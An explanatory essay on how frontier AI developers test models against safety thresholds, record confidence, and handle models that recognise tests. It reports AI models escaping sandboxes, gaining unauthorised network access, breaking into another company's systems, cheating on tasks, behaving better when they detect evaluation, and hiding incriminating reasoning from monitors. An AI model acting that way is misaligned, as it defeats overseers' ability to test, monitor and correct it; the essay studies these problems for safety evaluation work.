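# How AI developers' staff reach and record confidence that a model is safe

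## Who judges whether a model is safe, and when

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Before it trains a model further, lets its employees work with it or offers it to the public, some of its staff have to decide whether that step is safe enough. They test the model, argue about what the results mean and write down a safety judgement, which states that the model, used in a given way, poses no more than a certain level of risk. The employees who run the tests or judge the results are called internal evaluators. Outside reviewers may also examine the tests or the reasoning, but at both Anthropic and OpenAI the company's own leaders make the final decision.

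*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, dates the first such company policy to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which the developer must act, for instance by tightening security or holding back a release. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it.

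Evaluators run tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. A test can be a batch of problems that a computer scores, a session in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model (red-teaming), or a trial that measures how much better people do a task with the model's help (an uplift trial). If the results show that the model has not reached the threshold, that finding is called a rule-out.

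### Training, internal use, release

OpenAI's policy statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when staff train and test it in sealed-off computing environments (sandboxes); internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, or release. The model has to pass a safety review before internal deployment and another before release.

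Developers need to judge whether it is safe to continue training a model because a model already acts during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often with access to software tools, and receives a reward for success. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November statement, an OpenAI model in training used a gap in the network's configuration on 20 September 2026 to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

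A model can do harm before release, when only the developer's employees are using it. They may connect it to the wider internet, to the company's messages and code, and to its internal infrastructure. According to IT之家, the dangers OpenAI watches for at this stage include the model getting around security limits or sending confidential data where it should not go. Some of these failures appear only in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw it fail in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, and the company paused access. It built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole course of action, then restored limited access. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during internal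 testing, also happened before any release.

Judges need to be confident of different things at each stage. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on containment because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Judges therefore mainly assess whether the model could get out. Once employees use the model for real work, it is less contained, so more depends on how it behaves and whether monitoring would catch a lapse. Release also gives the public access, including people who want to misuse the model.

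A single finding can therefore require different precautions at different stages. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each category of risk: High, for capabilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open a new kind of route. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs stronger security controls, then safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, then safeguards against malicious users before release. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

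### The chain of decision at Anthropic

Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model of February 2026, gives an unusually full account of who did what. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, Anthropic sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels. Opus 4.6 had level 3 protections, and Anthropic had to judge whether the model had reached either of two higher thresholds. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The other was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

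Testing began during training. Evaluators examined several snapshots (copies of the model from different points in training), including "helpful-only" versions that lacked the safeguards and the training against harmful behaviour. When a model refuses to answer, evaluators learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in cyber or autonomous work, so the evaluators took all the snapshots' scores into account.

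Three specialist teams, named Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel, ran the capability tests and summarised their findings in a report. A separate Alignment Stress Testing team then reviewed and criticised it. The report and the criticism both went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. Anthropic also consulted external experts on the final results. Takeoff Intel issued a final version of the report, and the stress-testing team commented on that too. The officer and the chief executive determined that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither threshold and that Anthropic could release it with level 3 protections.

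The separation between authors and critics is the strongest feature of this arrangement, but the critics work for the same company, and in Anthropic's account they give feedback while the two executives decide. Staff also used Opus 4.6 itself, under time pressure, to repair the testing infrastructure and analyse results. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with bad aims could in this way influence the tools used to measure it. It did not think the risk was significant in this case, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent aims. That reasoning is somewhat circular if the tests for such aims ran on infrastructure that the model had helped to fix.

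### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, automated tests come first. For each test, staff choose in advance an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study by an outside organisation.

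If the model has crossed the threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. The group may then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

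That framework dates from April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version. The November 2026 statement keeps the advisory group and the board committee and covers all three stages, but OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR surveyed, is based on Critical Capability Levels. The company sets these levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. The framework has separate levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment.

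### Why scores no longer settle the matter

For a few years it was often easy to judge whether a model was safe. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from around the start of 2025, quotes Lawrence Chan of METR on the reasoning developers implicitly relied on, which was that a model is safe to release if it cannot do dangerous things. Specialists in safety engineering call this an inability argument, and a low test score is almost enough to support it. For example, a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a bioweapon.

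Models' scores rose, which is a problem because a test on which models score too high can no longer show whether they are below a threshold. Such a test is called saturated. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in 2023, and models matched human experts on it within a year. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, came out in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model had scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

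A saturated test does not prove that a model is dangerous, because most automated tests are easier than the real tasks they stand in for. Evaluators can be fairly sure that a model that fails the test would also fail the real task, but they learn much less from a pass. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, likewise says that some tests can help to rule out a threshold, but that a pass does not establish that the model has reached it. The company therefore describes its determination as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

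Opus 4.6 had reached this point in more than one field. On the automation of research, its scores had roughly reached the level below which Anthropic could easily have ruled out that it had crossed the threshold, so the company relied instead on its staff's impressions of the model in long, complex work and on a small survey of employees. On weapons, an uplift trial gave some reassurance, since Opus 4.6 helped participants slightly less than its predecessor had and its errors still led to protocols that would not work. Anthropic nevertheless said it could rule out the weapons threshold less clearly than it would like, partly because restrictions on information limited its understanding of who the attackers might be and which capabilities they lack.

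The policy set no formal threshold for cybersecurity, and Anthropic declared all its current tests in that area saturated. It cited scores of about 100% on the Cybench suite, with thirty attempts at each problem, and 66% on CyberGym, with one attempt. "Saturated" is a loose description of the CyberGym result, since the model left about a third of the tasks unsolved. But Anthropic's testers had also seen abilities that neither score captured, including some they had expected only from later models.

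By August 2026, OpenAI had reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of test results. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI evaluation, had told Transformer that inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, would fail within a year. His prediction was about right, though a little early. Anthropic could still make such an argument for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but only by relying on human judgement.

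Once a developer cannot argue that a model is incapable of harm, it has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not try to cause harm. Two kinds of document exist for this. In a safety case, the developer argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that using a system for a stated purpose carries no unacceptable risk. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. A risk report gathers the evidence for and against risk without having to argue that the system is safe. People in the field disagree about which document works better. Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on difficult and subjective assessments of capability. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February,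 shortly after the model's launch.

### The risk in the claim and the confidence behind it

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the weapons threshold, but wrote that it had "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about that conclusion. It is easy to confuse the conclusion, which is about the model, with the judges' confidence in it.

The distinction between a conclusion and confidence in it is harder to draw when the conclusion is itself a probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the analogy of a weather forecaster who expects sun all day tomorrow. Suppose it was not sunny on one in twenty of the days for which she forecast sun. If her record is a fair guide to how she will do in future, she can forecast sun and add that she is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% applies to her method and reasons, and is separate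 from the forecast even if the forecast is itself a probability.

Barrett and colleagues write a developer's belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of the probability of safety that the claim asserts and the confidence in the argument for the claim. They leave the form of the function open. An invented example shows why confidence in the argument matters so much. Suppose evaluators put the chance of a catastrophe from a release at 1 in 10,000 and are 90% confident in their argument, and that the chance is 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or roughly 1 in 900, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Halving the risk in the claim would barely change the total, but raising confidence from 90% to 99% would reduce it to about 1 in 5,000.

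A developer can also make a weaker safety claim in order to be more confident in it. It may have trouble being confident that a system poses no cyber risk at all, but find it easier to support the claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than a stated figure. A reader who sees only the claim cannot tell how confident the developer is in it.

Developers have hardly any record of outcomes against which to check their judgments about catastrophic harm, whereas a weather forecaster can check her predictions against a long record of sunny and wet days. Engineering standards for car electronics and aircraft software set the amount of assurance work for each level of risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no equivalent, so each developer decides for itself how much is enough.

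## Fixing the claim, the threshold and the default before testing

Each developer decides for itself how much assurance is enough, so its staff could set the threshold after seeing the results. They can guard against this by writing down, before the first test, the claim they hope to support, the results that would refute it, and what the company will do by default if the results are inconclusive.

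### A claim that can fail

The statement "the model is safe" is too vague for any test result to contradict. A testable claim has to specify the version of the model, what people will use it for, what counts as harm, how often that harm may happen and over what period.

In this invented example, a developer claims that, "used as an internal coding agent, the model takes a destructive action outside its authorised scope in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks". A coding agent is a model that writes, runs and changes software with little supervision. The claim specifies a use, a harm and a rate, but two evaluators could still interpret it differently and count different things. The table shows one way to complete the claim.

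| Part of the claim | What staff write down before testing |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact snapshot that employees will use, with its instructions, tools and settings |
| Use | Coding tasks that employees set in the company's own code, with no access to live customer systems |
| Harm | Deleting, overwriting or disabling code, data or a service when neither the request nor the standing rules allow it; attempts count even if a permission check stops them |
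| Rate | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, where a task runs from an employee's request to the agent's final report |
| Period | Three months, or until staff change the model, its tools or its permissions |

The version tested matters more here than in a test of capability. Anthropic counts the scores of every snapshot, which is cautious when testing for a capability. But the coding claim is about what the model tends to do, and a snapshot without safety training might delete files that the finished model would leave alone. Evaluators therefore need to test the version that employees will use. The settings matter too. Where it could, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, with and without extended thinking mode.

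A rate per task can also sound smaller than it is. If employees set the agent 50,000 tasks a week, a rate just under the limit allows almost five destructive actions a week, or about 65 over the three months. Managers might accept that if backups restore everything within an hour. The average can also hide failures that are concentrated in one kind of task. If 1% of the tasks involve clearing out old files and all the failures happen there, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 means 1 in 100 on those tasks, and staff would do better to make a separate claim about them.

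Next, the staff decide what would refute the claim. Suppose they plan to run 10,000 test tasks. A model exactly at the limit would produce five or more failures in only about 1 in 270 such rounds of testing, so they can agree in advance that five failures refute the claim. They might add that a single case of the agent hiding a deletion would also refute it, since their count of failures depends on accurate logs.

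Fewer than five failures, or even none, would not establish that the claim is true, because supporting it with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. The test is therefore quite likely to be inconclusive, and the default may end up determining what happens. A reasonable default for the coding agent is to let employees use it but require them to approve every command that deletes or overwrites something.

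OpenAI applies a default of this kind on a small scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026), OpenAI's monitoring system passes likely violations of critical security boundaries to staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a much broader default in *Declare and Justify*. They argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and should halt development if the justification is inadequate. These assumptions include that evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task it stands in for, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's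 full ability. The coding claim depends on similar assumptions, namely that the test tasks resemble the employees' real ones and that the model behaves in a test as it does at work.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that it is unclear how anyone could justify several of these assumptions for autonomous models. Their rule would therefore stop much frontier development now, which they would presumably accept. A company that agrees with their reasoning but will not halt can still list its assumptions and choose a default that limits the damage if one is false, as the approval rule does for the coding agent.

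### Whether committing in advance changes conclusions

Heart medicine provides striking evidence on advance commitment. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected the 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012, and recalculated the results with the same statistical test. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

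The investigators in all 25 later trials registered them publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, which required them to declare which outcome would count. None of the earlier investigators had registered theirs. In 12 of the later trials, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular outcome other than the declared one. If the investigators had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success in almost half of the trials.

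Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. The later trials did not compare treatments with stronger alternatives, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies sponsored or supplied 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and they could not rule out that explanation. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. Because so much may have changed around 2000, they do not claim that registration caused the drop.

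The kind of outcome measured also changed. By a count of the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones measured something short of a clinical event, such as blood pressure or artery width. A drug can often improve such measures without preventing a heart attack. But this change explains only part of the drop. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

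The evidence from cancer research is less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, after allowing for size, blinding and industry sponsorship. This may be because sponsors registered trials early when they expected them to go well.

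Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement, the registered report. A journal reviews the question, the methods and the planned analysis before the researchers collect any data, and agrees to publish the study whatever the result, provided they keep to the plan. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared the first hypothesis tested in each registered report with the first in each of 152 ordinary psychology articles, picked at random from a search for a phrase about testing hypotheses. Researchers reported support for 44% of the hypotheses in the registered reports and 96% in the ordinary articles.

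That gap probably overstates the effect of advance commitment. Journals tend to reject ordinary studies that find nothing, so the 96% partly reflects which studies were published. Researchers may also choose the registered format for hypotheses they doubt. Scheel and colleagues also did not match the two groups by journal or topic, as O'Mahony (2023) points out in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. O'Mahony paired each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal, published around the same time and as similar as possible in topic and design. The registered reports again had a lower rate of supported hypotheses, but this comparison still cannot separate the effect of the advance plan from the effect of the journal's promise to publish.

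Writing a plan down without that promise seems to do much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 psychology studies that had ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post their plan publicly but no journal reviews it first, with 193 others on related topics. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the others. O'Mahony notes that preregistered plans are often vague, that researchers often depart from them and that usually nobody holds them to account. Preregistration was associated with better planning, however. Of the preregistered studies, 55% had calculated how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others, and their median sample was 216 people instead of 116.

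A developer's evaluators, like all these researchers, can choose among measures once they know the scores, although the researchers usually hoped to find an effect and the evaluators may hope to find nothing dangerous. The contrast between registered reports and ordinary preregistration suggests that a test plan in the evaluators' own files will not be enough. Someone outside the team should approve the plan, the results that would refute the claim, and the default before testing starts, and the company has to be willing to act on either outcome. That is harder for a developer than for a journal, because accepting that a safety claim has failed may delay a launch, whereas publishing a null result does a journal little harm.

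### Ruled out, not ruled out, reached

When evaluators test a model against a capability threshold, they may conclude that the model has not reached it, that the model has reached it, or that they cannot rule this out. The company usually has only two options, to apply the stronger protections or to continue without them. It therefore needs to decide before testing which option it will take if evaluators cannot rule the threshold out.

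Before it tested Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had decided that an inconclusive result would have the same consequence as a positive one. *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's policy required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

The case arose in May 2025, when Anthropic released two models together. It ruled out the weapons threshold for Claude Sonnet 4 and kept it at level 2 protections. It could not clearly rule out the threshold for Claude Opus 4, which had done better on tasks about acquiring viruses and had worried experts more in red-teaming sessions. Several outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic released Opus 4 under level 3 protections as a "precautionary, provisional action" and ruled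 out the need for level 4.

This is precautionary classification, in which the developer treats a model as if it had reached a threshold without finding that it has. The judges do not have to resolve a hard question before the launch, and nobody gains lighter duties by declaring the evidence unclear. The approach also has drawbacks. The level 3 protections included filters that block certain exchanges about weapons and sometimes stop legitimate requests, as well as more than 100 security controls to keep thieves from copying the model.

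The arrangement worked partly because Anthropic had prepared for it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the protections although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. A developer without the next set of protections ready can follow the same rule only by holding the model back, which gives it a strong reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold. A provisional classification can also last a long time. Anthropic reserved the right to relax the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but its announcement set no date for deciding.

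Google has used an early-warning alert, set below the real threshold, to get more time to prepare. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview reached the alert level for cyberattacks in March 2025. Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach the threshold itself, and it sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues recommend such safety margins in general. A margin is only useful, though, if it is wider than the progress a model makes between tests. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a method for predicting that progress and that a sharp jump could cross the alert level and the threshold together.

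On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and less than a month later it concluded that the model had reached that threshold. After the first finding, it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with software tools. According to Help Net Security, monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also applied its strictest security controls to the model, and a significant number of training and testing jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run also remained on hold, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in in July.

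*Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, staff would have trained and tested Astra for another 25 days without the extra controls, and a model with strong cyber skills can already do damage at that stage. Precaution therefore matters at least as much during training as at release.

### When the thresholds themselves change

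A company that writes its own thresholds can rewrite them, and it has most reason to do so when a model comes close to crossing them. Newman and colleagues object to private companies alone deciding what is safe enough, and point out that food and drug manufacturers do not have that power. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them. Anthropic has faced suspicion of this kind since at least the launch of Opus 4, when a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused it of retreating just as a model first triggered level 3.

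The best test of the objection so far is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the same month it struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the higher weapons threshold. The new version replaces the safety levels with a requirement to make a strong argument that risks are low. Anthropic also withdrew its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, and now commits to holding back only if it is ahead of its competitors. The blogger thezvi adds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the dangers it checks for.

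Anthropic's main reason is that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong protections. On this view, a careful company does more good at the frontier than behind it. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do.

The difficulty of measurement is another argument for the policy rewrite. Nobody knows in advance where all the dangerous thresholds will be, and the experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that tests may be unable to show which side of a threshold a model is on. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argues that the rewrite preserves the old policy's purposes, which thezvi reports were to push the company to reduce risks, to try out practices and to build agreement about the dangers. Some points also remain firm: Level 3 protections should continue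 to apply across Anthropic's models, senior executives and the board can veto major advances in capability, and the company will publish regular risk reports.

thezvi is unpersuaded. The value of the old levels, in his view, was that they tied Anthropic's hands, so that it had to do what it had promised or admit that it had not. A company that decides for itself what counts as a strong argument can always produce one that it finds convincing. He sympathises with the difficulty of knowing every red line, but thinks it a bad sign if a developer cannot name any. He also passes on another critic's point: if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, then voluntary self-governance has failed, even if the company has been graceful in noticing it.

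The two reasons for the rewrite deserve different weight. Measurement is difficult, but that does not require a weaker commitment, because Anthropic's 2025 rule already treated an unclear result as a reason for stronger protections. The argument from competition does not depend on any test result, and Anthropic could have made much the same argument when it wrote its first policy. It acted on that argument only once its models were near the thresholds, as the critics would have predicted, although it may also have learned in the meantime that its rivals would not follow its example. In Anthropic's favour, it judged Opus 4.6 under the old policy before replacing that policy. OpenAI was also planning to revise its framework when Astra came close to a threshold, and still designated the model as Critical.

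On balance, the rewrite supports the objection, though more for the default than for the thresholds. The protections against ordinary weapons misuse did not get weaker, but Anthropic gave up its promise about what would happen if it could not show that a model was safe. That promise mattered most when the evidence was unclear.

Developers will sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold, since they set the early ones knowing little about later models. Suppose the coding agent takes six destructive actions in 10,000 test tasks, and its evaluators then conclude that a limit of 1 in 1,000 would be acceptable because the company has installed better backups. Even if they are right, the original claim has failed, and the record should show that, along with the date of the change and who approved it. The evaluators should then test the new claim on fresh tasks, because they chose the new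 limit knowing that the old results would meet it.

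## Telling evidence of safety from other reasons for believing it

Evaluators can fix a claim in advance, test it on fresh tasks and still learn very little, because a flawed model might have done just as well. A commentator who writes as nostalgebraist raised this problem after reading Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models of May 2025, asking whether Anthropic would have observed the same things it reported if the model were deceptive and misaligned.

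A clean test result, an expert's approval or anything else is evidence of safety only if it is more likely when the model is safe than when it is unsafe. Staff may also believe a model is safe for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, such as a launch date, and these reasons can feel much like evidence to them.

### How far a pass should move the estimate

The likelihood ratio makes nostalgebraist's question precise. It is the probability of an observation if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe. If the ratio is 1, the observation gives the judges no reason to change their estimate. A ratio below 1 is evidence of safety, and the lower the ratio, the stronger the evidence. A ratio above 1 is evidence against safety. To update their estimate, judges multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio.

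Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, or odds of 1 to 9. A safe model passes their test 95% of the time. If a flawed model would pass 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. Multiplying the odds by 0.84 lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 8.6%. If a flawed model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 2.3%.

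| | Flawed model passes 80% of the time | Flawed model passes 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Probability of a flaw after a pass | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 4 | 16 |
| Probability of a flaw after a failure | 31% | 64% |

A developer would report "the model passed" whether the model is safe or the test missed a flaw. To judge how strongly a pass supports safety, evaluators need to know how often a flawed model would pass. That is hard to find out because they have few models that they know to be flawed. They can train a model to have the flaw and see whether the test detects it, though a planted flaw may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident.

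The way a developer uses its tests can also make a pass less informative. nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic ran the same tests on successive snapshots and adjusted the training until most of them passed. In that case the released model would pass whether or not the underlying flaw remained, and the ratio would be close to 1. Anthropic staff who had helped write the assessment replied that they had not trained against a fixed set of tests for the serious behaviours, and that they gave less weight to tests whose results had guided training. They also thought a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up while they were testing early snapshots.

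This is the right kind of answer, because it identifies something a deceptive model would have done differently. But it relies on the model being bad at deception. One staff member said he believed Opus 4 was not faking good behaviour mainly because it could not do so without help. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

Sometimes a pass means little because the test measures the wrong thing. Ryan reports an example that Anthropic gave in November 2026 in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a user in crisis who needed support or directions to human help. If evaluators are worried about that failure, a high refusal rate should not reassure them and may even be a bad sign.

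### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It makes a pass weaker evidence of safety by raising the rate at which flawed models pass. Suppose a flawed model passes 20% of the time when it mistakes the test for real work, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 75% of tests, it will pass 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 80% of the time. A good test is then as weak as the weak one in the table, even though its content is unchanged. Running more tests of the same kind may not help much, since a model that recognises one will probably recognise others like it.

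Recognising a test can also inflate a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. After a better search for unintended solutions, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%. But a model that can identify the test it is taking could also work out what the testers hope to see.

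In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the model scores higher on evaluation awareness than its recent predecessors. An investigator examines each transcript of an automated behaviour audit with interpretability tools, which read the model's internal states, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

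The 43% may include tests in which recognition made no difference, for instance because the model remarked that the scenario looked artificial and then carried on as it would have anyway. It therefore shouldn't be read as the share of tests that Mythos 5.2 passed only because it recognised them. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A reader would need that estimate to work out a likelihood ratio.

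Other measurements from 2026 are also high, but their methods differ, so they do not form a trend. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the research, reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behaviour tests. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

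Evaluators cannot measure a model's awareness of being tested just by counting how often the model mentions it. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Opus 4.6 system card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did. Further analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic likewise reported in June that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words.

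Anthropic tested how evaluation awareness affects behaviour by suppressing the internal representations of it in Opus 4.6 and repeating its audits. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from an operator and to help with misuse, while most other results barely changed. Anthropic inferred that Opus 4.6 might be somewhat more open to misuse in real use than its tests suggest. It also offered a more reassuring explanation: considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same with real ones. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right.

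A small outside experiment found a larger effect in Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line at the top describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Most tests also don't include a line saying that they are tests. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the 7% result would have greatly underestimated how often the model cheated without that line.

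This makes one of the best results for Mythos 5.2 harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Either better behavior or a better ability to recognize tests could explain the drop.

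The figures for other models suggest that awareness of being tested is not the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores in the audits, yet Opus 5.5 broke the rules of the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. The difference in their rule-breaking is probably not due to how often they recognise a test, unless they differ much more on this in the sandbox than in the audits.

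OpenAI's results for Astra raise a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour or poorer detection. Forkast reports that Astra is easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone, which makes poorer detection less likely. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors also comes mostly from tests in which staff told it to try.

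Six days after it published the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5.2's suspicion of being tested makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and interpretability. Transcripts of real work are especially useful because they come from the conditions evaluators want to know about. A developer could also repeat its tests with and without signs that they are tests, as peralice did, and publish the difference in results.

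### Grounds that are not evidence

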